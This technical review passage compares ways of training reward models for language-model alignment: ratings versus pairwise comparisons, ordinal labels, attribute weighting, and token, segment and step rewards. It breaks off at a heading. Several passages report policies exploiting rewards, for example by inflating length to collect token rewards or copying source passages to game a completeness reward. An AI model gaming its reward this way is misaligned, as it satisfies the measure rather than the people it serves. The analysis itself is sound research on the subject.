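They conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the loss uses all the information in them. Regression and scaled Bradley–Terry performed about equally well, while the regular Bradley–Terry loss, which discards preference strength, did worse. Extrapolating the best model's weights raised its score to 94.1, then the highest on the public leaderboard.

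Small differences in this table mean little. When the researchers removed 42 prompts that overlapped with RewardBench and retrained the 93.7 model, its score fell to 93.3, a larger change than the difference between regression and scaled Bradley–Terry. They also reported the best RewardBench score among up to four saved versions of the model for each run. The regular loss's deficit of 1.2 to 1.5 points is more believable, but it comes from single runs.

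Two other results complicate the conclusion. The margin loss used the strength labels but gained nothing overall, so how a loss uses the information also matters. Wang and colleagues then used the annotators' written justifications for their preferences, training a model on about 6,000 examples to write a justification before naming the better response. It scored 88.1, while a similar model that only named the better response scored 90.0, so the extra information in the justifications did not help here.

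Their claim that ratings and comparisons complement each other has better support. Starting from the regression model, scaled training on the collected comparisons raised the score from 93.0 to 93.7, while scaled training on comparisons derived from the ratings left it at 92.9. The collected comparisons therefore seem to contain information that the ratings lack, though a gain of 0.7 is not far above the noise. Training on comparisons first and then ratings gave only 92.2. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the range of the Bradley–Terry scores, which were far from the 0 to 4 range used in the regression loss.

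The best model's rewards on RewardBench responses ran from −33.5 to 2.65, and a response with a reward of −15 was equally likely to be the better or the worse of its pair. A regression model's scores typically stay between 0 and 4, and each has a stated meaning, such as "mostly helpful" for 3. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend regression for filtering training data by an absolute threshold, and Bradley–Terry models for reinforcement learning.

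NVIDIA later used both losses. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) kept the scaled loss for its conventional reward models, while *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained with the regular loss.

### The same test with smaller models

Ratings appear to work much better than comparisons for smaller models. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 language models of up to about 10 billion parameters on each version of the NVIDIA data. Regression scored higher on RewardBench for 37 of the models, and by an average of 13 points across all 40.

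A gap that large probably reflects failed training more than weaker labels. RewardBench's Chat category contrasts good and bad responses in ordinary conversation and is easy for most reward models. The Bradley–Terry version of Falcon3-7B scored 50.6% there, about chance, while its regression version scored 96.6%. Ahrabian and colleagues report more overfitting and instability with Bradley–Terry training. It also got fewer updates, about 106 from one pass over the comparisons in batches of 64, compared with about 630 from two passes over the ratings.

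Their figures do not support their suggestion that the gap shrinks for stronger base models such as Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Such a trend would explain why NVIDIA found so little difference at 70 billion parameters. But the gaps for those two models were 15.8 and 10.4 points, above and below the average, respectively, and the widest gap, 28.2 points, was for Falcon3-10B, one of the best regression models.

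*Poolwise* tuned each of the two methods with 24 trials on the same 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs. With Qwen3-1.7B as the base model, they scored almost the same on held-out pairs, at 74.5% and 74.8%. This matches the result at 70 billion parameters and suggests that careful tuning removes most of the gap.

### Learning levels and learning differences

The regression loss already contains a comparison. If a model's errors on two responses to one prompt are $e_1$ and $e_2$, the average squared error splits into two parts:

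$$\frac{e_1^2 + e_2^2}{2} = \left(\frac{e_1 - e_2}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first part measures the error in the gap between the responses, and the second measures the error in their average level. Suppose the ratings are 4 and 2 and the model predicts 3 and 1. The predicted gap is right, so the first part is 0. Both predictions are a point too low, so the second part is 1. A developer with ratings can therefore train on both parts or only on the first.

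In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) analyze when fitting ratings leads to better decisions and when fitting the differences between them does. They treat a response's average rating as the sum of a part the model can learn and a part $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt and that the model may be unable to learn. For example, annotators might have graded one prompt's responses strictly for reasons that don't show in the text. A loss on differences between responses to the same prompt cancels $b(x)$, but a loss on ratings has to fit it, which can distort what the model learns about the responses. They construct a case in which fitting ratings fails to pick the best response, while fitting differences picks it with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of prompts grows.

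Cancelling the level also discards information. When most prompts come with two responses of nearly equal quality, but quality varies widely between prompts, the model learns little from the differences. With ratings, it can also learn from the contrast between a good response to one prompt and a bad response to another. For models that are linear in a fixed set of features, Lee and colleagues find that neither loss is always better. In their simulations, ratings worked better when $b(x)$ was zero and informative pairs were rare, and differences worked better once $b(x)$ was large enough.

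Another test used language-model data. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 1,000 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and three existing reward models rated them. Linear models were trained on 800 of the prompts and tested on picking the best responses to the other 200. With at least 64 rated responses per training prompt, fitting differences gave significantly better choices for all three reward models. With 512, it reduced the shortfall from the best available response by 10% to 24%. Human-rated datasets have far fewer responses per prompt, and HelpSteer2 has only two.

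*Poolwise* reports results that fit this pattern. It compares regression models trained on both parts of the loss with models trained on differences alone, measuring how often each correctly orders two responses to the same prompt. After training on HelpSteer2 pairs, the 1.7-billion-parameter model got 68.1% right with both parts and 65.0% with differences alone. After training on the older HelpSteer dataset, which has four responses per prompt, differences alone did slightly better, at 76.1% against 75.3%. The datasets differ in other ways, so the number of responses may not explain the different result. The HelpSteer2 result still shows that learning the level of a prompt's ratings can help a model order the responses to that prompt.

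### Comparisons with more than two grades

A developer can also get more from comparisons by treating the label as a number between 0 and 1. In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) let $z$ be 1 when the first response is better, 0 when the second is better, and something in between for a slight preference or a tie. The loss is

$$-z\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-z)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

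where $\Delta$ is now the first response's reward minus the second's. With $z = 1$ this is the regular Bradley–Terry loss. With $z = 0.75$ it has a minimum at a gap of 1.10, and with $z = 0.5$ the minimum is at 0. Intermediate labels thus give a pair a definite target and, like stated payments, can prevent reward collapse.

Liu and colleagues assume that the labels are right on average, so that if 70% of people prefer the first response, the average label is 0.7. If the only labels are 0 and 1, their variance is 0.21. If annotators may also answer 0.5, and their answers are a mix of 0.5 and 1 that averages 0.7, the variance falls to 0.06. Adding 0.2 and 0.8 as options can reduce it to 0.02, and if every label were exactly 0.7, it would be zero. Liu and colleagues prove that lower-variance labels reduce a model's capacity to fit noise, as measured by Rademacher complexity. They show that any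 graded labels that meet the assumption are at least as good as binary ones by this measure.

To test this, they simulated the annotators with a strong 27-billion-parameter reward model. It estimated the probability that each response was better, and they drew labels from that probability in four formats. The "oracle" format used the probability itself. The table shows the accuracy of two small reward models on RewardBench, averaged over five runs.

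| Labels | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Oracle | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding one middle grade. On new pairs from the training dataset, all four formats were within a percentage point of each other.

The simulation favours finer labels in two ways. The simulated annotators used the grades exactly as the theory requires, which people may not do, and finer labels let the small models copy more of what a much stronger reward model had learned. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. NVIDIA's annotators instead used it when the difference was minor, even though nearly everyone might agree on which response was better. This loss is designed for labels that record agreement, which need different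 instructions from labels that record the size of an improvement.

Many developers discard comparisons that show a weak preference or none. According to Liu and colleagues, Meta's annotators for Llama 3 graded their preferences on four levels, but Meta merged the top two and discarded pairs with the lower two. Wang and colleagues excluded the 22% of pairs whose preferences averaged zero. The ordinal loss can keep these pairs as ties.

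In a separate test, Liu and colleagues varied the share of ties among 32,768 training pairs. Replacing a quarter of the pairs with ties hardly changed the Llama model's RewardBench accuracy (76.6% to 76.7%) and raised the Gemma model's from 83.2% to 84.9%. With half the pairs tied, both models scored slightly lower than with none. Training only on ties failed, as expected, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every response the same reward.

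Ties had a much larger effect on the size of the gaps. Liu and colleagues also used the same loss to measure how far each model's predicted probabilities were from those of the simulated annotators. With a quarter of the pairs tied, this loss fell from 1.04 to 0.33 for Llama and from 6.48 to 0.60 for Gemma. Without ties, the models were far too confident. The improvement from ties barely shows in pairwise accuracy, but it would matter for training with a KL penalty.

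The Rao–Kupper model, an older statistical method, handles ties by adding a parameter for how often people declare them. Liu and colleagues argue that it is needlessly complicated for reward models. Predicting a draw is useful in football, but a reward model only has to score responses.

### Good or bad, without a pair

Some feedback covers only one response, such as a thumbs-down from a user who saw no alternative. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method from 2024, trains a language model directly on single responses marked good or bad.

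The most closely matched tests of separate reward models split each comparison into one good example and one bad one. Sun and colleagues did this for the classifiers that generally beat their Bradley–Terry models. *Poolwise* includes a regression model trained to predict 1 for the preferred response and 0 for the other. At 1.7 billion parameters, it got 75.3% of held-out pairs right, slightly more than the models trained on ratings or comparisons. At 0.6 billion, it got 65.0% right, against 68.6% for the model trained on full ratings. The smaller model had also learned little about whether a response fits its prompt, since moving a response to an unrelated prompt lowered the response's score by only 0.7 standard deviations.

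These tests show that a reward model can often learn the order of responses without processing them in pairs. They are weaker evidence about real thumbs-up data, where a user may mark every response to a prompt as bad. Such labels contain information about how good the responses to a prompt are overall, which is missing from labels made by splitting comparisons. But users differ in how readily they approve of an answer. Comparisons avoid that problem because the same person judges both responses.

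### What pairwise accuracy leaves out

Most of these experiments judge a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. This measure favours comparisons because the Bradley–Terry loss trains a model to do the same task, ordering two responses to the same prompt. A regression model must also learn how good the responses are, which pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. Suppose one model scores two good answers to one prompt 3.9 and 3.1 and two bad answers to another prompt 0.9 and 0.1, while a second model scores both pairs 1 and −1. Both models have perfect accuracy, but only the first model's scores would let a developer identify and discard the bad answers. Ratings kept up with comparisons despite this disadvantage, which counts in their favour.

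*Poolwise* shows that reward models with similar pairwise accuracy can differ in how well they select responses from a pool covering many prompts. Its 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on ratings and on comparisons had almost the same accuracy on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. When each selected the top-scoring 30% of such a pool, the ratings model's selection had an average human rating 0.18 points higher on a scale from 0 to 4 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.24). The pool came from the older HelpSteer data, so part of the difference could arise because the ratings model was better at ordering responses to the same prompt in that data.

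Newer benchmarks have not settled whether ratings or comparisons train better reward models. RewardBench 2 tests more than whether a model orders a pair of responses correctly, but nobody seems to have used it to compare models trained on ratings and on comparisons of the same responses. The closest experiment is in *ResponseRank*, where adding preference strength to comparisons made no significant difference.

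As a more direct test, Wang and colleagues turned their three comparison losses into versions of DPO and trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model with each. The scaled version scored 52.9 on Arena-Hard, the regular version 52.8 and the margin version 52.6, although the scaled loss had beaten the regular one by 1.2 points on RewardBench. The source of the comparisons had a clearer effect. Regular DPO scored 47.7 on Arena-Hard when trained on comparisons derived from ratings, about five points lower than when trained on the collected comparisons. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which also uses a language model as judge, it scored 32.6 against 40.4. Converting ratings into comparisons seems to be a poor substitute for asking people to compare. Wang and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning with a matched pair of reward models, one trained on ratings and one on comparisons.

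*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on both comparisons and ratings. The 2-billion-parameter model had one output for comparisons and another for ratings of several qualities. A language model was trained against it on prompts unlike those in the reward model's data, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward. The combined model led to higher true rewards than a Bradley–Terry model and several other alternatives. Using only its comparison output worked about as well as averaging both outputs, so the ratings probably helped by improving the representation that the two outputs share. However, the combined model had extra labels, so the experiment supports adding ratings to comparisons but doesn't show which is better alone.

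The most direct test comes from image generation. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares a reward model trained on people's scores for single images with one trained on their choices between two images. Both models judged aesthetic quality and texture, and both learned from images made by the same pool of generators. The developers found that reinforcement learning with the score-trained model gave finer detail and fewer artefacts, and they adopted absolute scores for all reward models of this type in the final system. Their evidence is a visual comparison of sample images. Scores for texture also may not behave like scores for chatbot answers.

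## Scoring separate qualities and separate parts of a response

Ratings and graded comparisons contain more information than a plain ranking, but a reward model trained on them usually still gives the whole response a single score. Researchers have used two methods to break this score down. Some score separate qualities, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and combine the scores using weights. Others score parts of the response, such as sentences, tokens or reasoning steps, so that training can target the part at fault.

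### Weights that change with the prompt

A reward model's last layer can easily produce one score per attribute, and developers fit those scores to people's ratings by regression. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning need a single number, so developers have to combine the scores, usually with a fixed weighted sum. Fixed weights suit some prompts better than others, since safety should count for a lot when a request could lead to a dangerous response and for very little in an algebra problem.

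*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) made the weights depend on the prompt. Its reward model, ArmoRM, works in four steps.

1. It scores the response on 19 attributes. The ratings came from eight datasets with different scales, which the researchers converted to a range of 0 to 1. Each response had ratings for only some attributes, so the loss skipped the rest. They started from an existing Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer.
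2. It corrects for length. Most attribute scores rise with verbosity, so ArmoRM replaces each score $r_i$ with $r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i r_{\text{verbose}}$. The researchers chose $\lambda_i$ so that the corrected score had no rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback dataset.
3. A small network called the gate reads the prompt, without the response, and outputs 19 weights $g_i(x)$. The weights are never negative and always sum to 1.
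4. The reward is the weighted sum $R(x,y) = \sum_i g_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y)$.

The gate was trained on about a million ordinary comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss on $\beta R$, with the rest of the model frozen. The multiplier $\beta$ is needed because the attribute scores are so close together. Without it, a gap of 0.01 in $R$ would mean a 50.2% chance of preferring the higher-scoring response, and the starting value of $\beta = 100$ raises that to 73%.

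A made-up example shows how the gate can reverse a result. One prompt asks for a limerick about the moon landing, and the other asks for a one-sentence answer giving the maximum daily dose of a painkiller. Each prompt gets two responses. The first follows the requested form but contains a factual error, and the second is accurate but ignores the form.

| | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Reward for the limerick (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | Reward for the dose (weights 0.2 and 0.8) |
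|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right form, factual error | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Accurate, wrong form | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

The attribute scores are the same for both prompts, but the winner changes. With equal weights, the accurate response would win both times, by 0.70 to 0.65, so the person who wanted a limerick would not get one.

The gate can also give prompts different spreads of rewards, whereas ranking-based training at its limit gives every prompt the same spread. ArmoRM's safety attribute came from binary labels (safe or unsafe), so scores should form two clusters on a prompt where safety dominates and a continuous range on a prompt weighted towards helpfulness. However, the gate learned only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt, which don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores.

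On RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model inside it and 89.3 for an NVIDIA reward model with 340 billion parameters. (This version of the overall score includes some older test sets at half weight.) Relative to the Bradley–Terry model, accuracy rose from 65.1% to 76.8% on hard chat and from 86.4% to 97.3% on reasoning, but fell from 99.4% to 96.9% on ordinary chat. The gains come from the ratings, the extra comparisons, the length correction and the gate together. Wang and colleagues did not report a version with fixed weights, so their results don't show how much the prompt-dependent weights contributed.

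### What the weights explain

They mainly wanted a reward model whose scores people could understand. If 60% of a high score came from length, a developer could see and remove the problem. Their page for the released model, *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, lists the largest weights for a prompt requesting synonyms of "beautiful": 0.20 for code complexity, −0.11 for verbosity and 0.08 for instruction-following. The negative weight on verbosity corrects for length, but code complexity has no obvious connection with synonyms.

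Overlapping attributes are a likely reason. The 19 attributes include two kinds of helpfulness, as well as correctness and truthfulness, which are similar. Wang and colleagues kept such pairs separate because different judges had rated them under different instructions (about 200 people in the United States for one dataset, GPT-4 for another). When two attributes rise and fall together, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the total score, so the comparisons cannot determine how the gate should divide the weight between them. The weights may then produce a sensible ranking without showing why a response scored well.

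### Language models trained with attribute scores

Developers have widely used ArmoRM to label training data. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced a method for training language models directly on comparisons, first ranked responses with a model called PairRM. Switching to ArmoRM raised the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 44.7% to 53.7%. *RePO* (2025), a later method of the same kind, also used ArmoRM's rankings and reported a significant improvement from them. These results show that ArmoRM is a good labeller, but not that its attributes are the reason, because both methods used only the order of its combined scores.

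A single comparison by a large model may label data better. In *Towards Improved Preference Optimization Pipeline* (2024), ArmoRM agreed with a model judge on 75.3% of pairs, while Llama-3.1 70B, which compared responses directly, agreed on 82.3%. Llama-3.1 70B is almost nine times as large as ArmoRM, so the difference may be due to size.

Zhang and colleagues tested attributes more directly in the experiments that combined comparisons and ratings. They reasoned that several scores would be harder for a language model to exploit than one, because a trick that raises one score may lower another. They first trained a Bradley–Terry model and an attribute model separately and averaged their scores. This gave higher true rewards in reinforcement learning than two established defences against exploitation, but did worse in best-of-n than the Bradley–Terry model alone. They blame the best-of-n result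 on the attribute model, which had few human ratings to learn from.

Training both outputs on one shared network largely fixed this. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the attribute scores' accuracy on RewardBench rose from 66.0% to 79.9% when the network was also trained on 40,000 comparisons. This makes the method practical, because attribute ratings are expensive and comparisons are plentiful. But the extra attributes do not always add much. In NVIDIA's tests on HelpSteer2, a model trained on the helpfulness rating alone did as well as one trained on all five attributes, perhaps because annotators already consider correctness and clarity when they rate helpfulness.

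### Marking the errors in an answer

The founding study of rewards for parts of a response is by Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They asked annotators to mark mistakes in long answers to factual questions. Each question came with passages from Wikipedia, and a small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. Fifteen workers, selected by a qualification test, looked for three kinds of error:

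- irrelevant, repeated or incoherent text, marked as a span of words
- facts that the passages contradict or do not support, also marked as a span
- missing information, marked by pointing to the passage sentences that contain it.

Workers could assign only one kind of error to each span, and they did not check irrelevant text for accuracy. They also rewrote each answer to correct its errors. Irrelevance, repetition and incoherence made up 76% of the marked spans, and 75% of answers lacked some information. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But on 300 answers that two people annotated, they agreed 83% of the time on whether a clause was irrelevant, 92% on whether a sentence had a factual error, and 85% on whether an answer was complete.

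Wu and colleagues therefore trained three reward models that score text at different intervals. The relevance model gives +1 or −1 after every sub-sentence (text between commas or semicolons), the factuality model does the same after every sentence, and the completeness model gives one score at the end. They trained the completeness model on comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry loss, because earlier work had found comparisons more reliable for judging whole answers. They built the comparisons automatically by checking which of two answers covered more of the information in the corrected version.

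The rewards enter training through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF. PPO can assign a reward to any token. For token $t$, the reward is

$$r_t = \sum_{k} \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}(t = T_j^k)\, w_k R_k(x,y,j) \;-\; \beta \log \frac{P_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $R_k(x,y,j)$ is reward model $k$'s score for segment $j$, $T_j^k$ is the last token of that segment, and $w_k$ is the model's weight. The last term is the KL penalty, where $a_t$ is the token and $s_t$ is the text before it. The weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

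Suppose an answer has two sentences and a completeness score of 0.2. The first sentence has a relevant sub-sentence followed by an irrelevant one. The second has a single sub-sentence, which is relevant but false. Without the penalty, the language model receives +0.3 after the first sub-sentence, −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2 at the end of the first sentence, and +0.3 − 0.5 + 0.06 = −0.14 at the end of the answer. An ordinary reward model would give only one number, on the last token.

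PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward still to come from each point in the text. Tokens become more likely when the rewards after them exceed the prediction, and less likely when the rewards are below it. If each sentence gets its own reward, a lower reward than predicted mostly affects the tokens of that sentence, whereas with a single reward at the end, the value model has to learn which of a hundred tokens caused it.

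### Toxic text: the same total, delivered sooner

The first experiment in the study isolates the timing of the reward. GPT-2 continued web text that tends to provoke offensive replies, and Perspective, an existing toxicity detector, scored the continuations from 0 to 1. The ordinary reward was 1 minus the toxicity of the whole continuation. The sentence-level reward was the fall in toxicity caused by each sentence:

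$$r_j = \text{Tox}(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - \text{Tox}(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

If toxicity is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.6 after the second and 0.5 after the third, the sentence-level rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They sum to −0.5, which is 1 less than the ordinary reward of 0.5. This difference is the same for every continuation, so the two rewards rank continuations identically, and the sentence-level version only adds information about where the toxicity arose.

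Wu and colleagues scored the most toxic of four continuations for each prompt and averaged these scores over prompts. The average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with the ordinary reward and 0.081 with the sentence-level reward. The sentence-level version also learned faster and wrote more fluently, as measured by a larger language model. These results are averages of three runs. However, the researchers tuned the two versions separately to reach similar fluency, and the sentence-level version ended up with a weaker penalty for moving away from GPT-2 (0.1 instead of 0.3). The continuations were at most 48 tokens long, and the same detector supplied the reward and measured the final toxicity.

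### Long answers: against a single preference reward

For the question-answering experiment, the same workers also compared four answers to each question, which gave six pairs per question. An ordinary reward model learned from the 14,981 pairs that were not ties. Marking errors in one answer took about as long as comparing four answers, about six minutes per question. The workers also agreed more about specific errors than about which answer was better.

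People then judged 200 test answers. Training on the three separate rewards produced fewer factual errors and less irrelevant text than training on the preference reward. Training on the preference reward made irrelevance worse than it had been before reinforcement learning. Answers from the model trained on separate rewards were more complete than those from the preference-trained model in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Judges found them better overall in 30.5% of cases, worse in 24.5% and equally good in the rest.

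Chance could easily produce that overall result of 61 wins against 49 losses (p is about 0.25). The lead in completeness, 39 to 19, is much harder to explain by chance. The study is therefore good evidence that marking particular errors reduces those errors, but weak evidence that readers prefer the resulting answers.

The preference reward was also a weak baseline. It predicted the workers' choices on new pairs only 57.2% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the completeness model ordered 70.9% of its pairs correctly. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that overall quality is ambiguous when answers contain several kinds of error. That seems right for these answers, which came from one small model and were mostly copied from the same passages. InstructGPT's contractors agreed fairly often about more varied responses, so a preference reward would probably do better on ordinary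 chatbot data.

Adding the two extra reward models increased training time by only about 1%. Designing the feedback was a larger burden, because somebody has to decide which errors matter for a task and how finely to mark them. The three categories suit factual answers drawn from passages but would be little use for poems. Developers can instead write new criteria for each prompt.

### Rewards for every token

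People cannot practically judge every token, so *TLCR* (2024) derives token labels from ordinary comparisons. GPT-4 reads the winning and losing responses and improves the losing one with as few edits as possible. Tokens it removes or replaces become negative examples, tokens it adds or substitutes become positive, and unchanged tokens are neutral. If GPT-4 changes "The CEO is Elon Musk" to "The CEO is Grant Reid", "Elon Musk" is labeled negative, "Grant Reid" positive, and the other words neutral.

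A 7-billion-parameter model then learns to predict the probability $D$ that a token is positive, with a target of 0.5 for neutral tokens. The reward for each token is $2D - 1$, so a probability of 0.95 gives +0.9 and 0.2 gives −0.6. Earlier methods used fixed rewards of +1, 0 and −1.

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B with several rewards and evaluated it on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations from 1 to 10.

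| Reward used in PPO | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| One reward per response, from the original comparisons | 4.68 |
| One reward per response, from losers paired with GPT-4's edits | 4.21 |
| Fixed token rewards of +1, 0 and −1 | 4.89 |
| Continuous token rewards | 5.04 |

The second row shows that using GPT-4's edits without the token rewards did worse than using the original data, so better data from GPT-4 does not seem to explain the gain. GPT-4 both edited the data and judged the results, but five human annotators reached a similar verdict. Choosing among responses from four models, they picked the response from the model trained on continuous token rewards 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the models were equally good.

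Token rewards can give a model an incentive to change the length of its responses. When the researchers kept only the positive rewards, the model wrote longer and longer responses to collect more of them. With only the negative rewards, it wrote shorter ones. In both cases, its text drifted far from the starting model's. Balancing positive and negative rewards prevented this, but the problem would presumably return if the reward model scored the average token slightly too high.

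*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (2025) assigns rewards to segments, which are larger than a token and smaller than a whole response. It reports that the reward model has to match how training uses it. An ordinary whole-response model gave poor rewards for segments, so developers cannot get the benefit by applying an existing reward model to pieces of text. A segment model that supplied only one reward per response did slightly worse than an ordinary model.

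### Rewards for reasoning steps

In mathematics, the natural unit to score is a step of the solution. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) is the best-known study of step rewards, also called process rewards. People labelled about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions as correct, incorrect or neutral. A reward model trained on those labels picked a correct solution from many attempts for 78% of a sample of problems, compared with 72% for a model trained only on whether the final answer was right. The study tested only selection, and OpenAI did not use the step rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions.

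Step rewards have had less success in training. DeepSeek tried them for its R1 reasoning model but gave them up, according to its January 2025 report. The developers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. They also concluded that a language model would learn to exploit a learned step reward. They still considered step reward models useful for ranking finished solutions, but they trained R1 mainly on whether its final answers were correct, which a program can check.

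Large-scale reasoning training has mostly followed R1. For example, the mathematics and coding experiments in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reward correct final answers and passed tests, but not intermediate steps. In mathematics, the reward for a whole response improved because programs could check the answer, which removed much of the need to divide the reward among steps. This does not help with essays or advice, where no program can check the answer.

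### Choosing the weights

Every method that adds up several rewards needs weights, and small changes in the weights can greatly affect the model's output. When Wu and colleagues raised the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4, answers became about a quarter shorter, and the share of sentences that the factuality model passed fell from 82% to 76%. Lowering the weight to 0.2 had the opposite effects. Each reward also limited how far the language model exploited the others. Without the relevance reward, answers became about three quarters longer, because the model copied large parts of the passages to satisfy the completeness reward. Without the factuality reward, it answered briefly and invented facts.

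The researchers present this as an advantage because developers can tailor a model to users who want short or thorough answers. But they chose the weights by searching for values under which all three rewards rose during training, which does not show that readers would want that balance.

Changing a reward's weight sometimes has almost no effect. NVIDIA's Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Writing short answers is easier to learn than solving mathematics problems, so such models reached nearly the full length reward early in training, while their accuracy fell. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on the AIME mathematics competition by less than 1.5 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

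They got better results by making the length reward conditional on a correct answer. Under the plain sum, a short wrong answer earns one point, the same as a long correct one, but under the conditional rule it earns nothing. AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, although the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. After this change, adjusting the weight also had the expected effect. A conditional rule can therefore do better than a weighted sum, but the developer has to know in advance which quality comes first.

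The training algorithm can also change the rewards' weights without anyone intending it. GRPO usually adds the rewards before dividing by their spread, so with two responses, a win on one reward counts the same as a win on both. Liu and colleagues propose standardising each reward separately before adding them, so a win on both counts twice as much. This raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs, when a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to call software tools in a set format.

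But standardising each reward also discards the size of the differences. Suppose one response scores 0.90 for accuracy and 0.49 for style, and another scores 0.10 and 0.51. The first leads by 1.39 to 0.61 in total. After separate standardising, its large win on accuracy and tiny loss on style cancel out, so both responses get the same advantage. The method suits pass-or-fail rewards, which make up most of those experiments, better than graded attribute scores.

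With a prompt-dependent gate, nobody has to choose the weights by hand, but the gate learns them from comparisons that pool many people's preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) examines what happens when a model's users want a different balance of attributes. It trains a small Llama model on preferences built from one mix of ArmoRM's attributes and evaluates it on five attributes, three of which were not used in training.

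*Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lets each user set a target level for every attribute. A language model scores the available responses, and the system picks the one whose scores are closest to the target. Targets can express preferences that weights cannot. If three responses have verbosity scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, a user who wants a medium-length answer can set a target of 0.5, whereas a positive weight on verbosity favours the longest response and a negative weight favours the shortest. Five attributes with five levels each give 3,125 possible targets, so the method still depends on users knowing what they want. It also only selects among existing responses and does not train a model to write better ones.

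## Replacing the single score with a distribution or a pairwise function

Attribute scores and step rewards need new kinds of labels, but another group of proposals mostly trains on ordinary comparisons and changes the reward model's output instead. Some of these models give each response a probability distribution over scores. Others take two responses and return the probability that people prefer the first. Both can represent preferences that a single score can't. But best-of-n and reinforcement learning still need one number per response, so the richer output helps only if it changes that number for the better.

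### A probability for every rating

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model, which gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. The model learns these probabilities from plain comparisons between responses.

1. A language model receives the prompt, one response and a list of criteria, with an instruction to rate the response from 1 to 9.
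2. The probabilities that its next token is "1", "2" and so on, rescaled to sum to 1, become the distribution $p(i \mid x,y)$. The model needs no new output layer.
3. For a pair of responses, training treats the two ratings as independent draws and computes the chance that the winner's rating is higher:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{9} p(i \mid x,y_w) \sum_{j=1}^{i-1} p(j \mid x,y_l).$$

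The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. Here is an example with three ratings instead of nine.

| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Other response | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The preferred response can win with a 2 if the other gets a 1, which has probability 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. It can also win with a 3 if the other gets a 1 or a 2, which adds 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. The total is 0.63, so the loss is 0.46. The other response wins with probability 0.11, and the remaining 0.26 is the probability of a tie, which the formula counts as a failure. Moving 0.1 of the preferred response's probability from 2 to 3 raises the total to 0.66, so training pushes preferred responses toward higher scores and rejected ones toward lower scores.

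The Bradley–Terry model is a special case of the continuous version of this idea. It corresponds to adding Gumbel noise of a fixed shape to each response's reward, so training can only shift the response's distribution up or down. The ordinal model can also make the distribution narrow, wide or two-peaked.

Comparisons alone still don't determine the absolute level of the ratings. The loss reaches zero whenever the winner's possible ratings all lie above the loser's, so ratings of 9 and 8 fit a comparison as well as 2 and 1 do. Reward collapse is also still possible. If a prompt has nine strictly ranked responses, the only perfect fit gives them the ratings 1 to 9 in order, whether the prompt asks for a capital city or a story. With four responses, many ways of spacing the ratings fit perfectly, and the loss doesn't favour the right one.

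### Anchoring the scale

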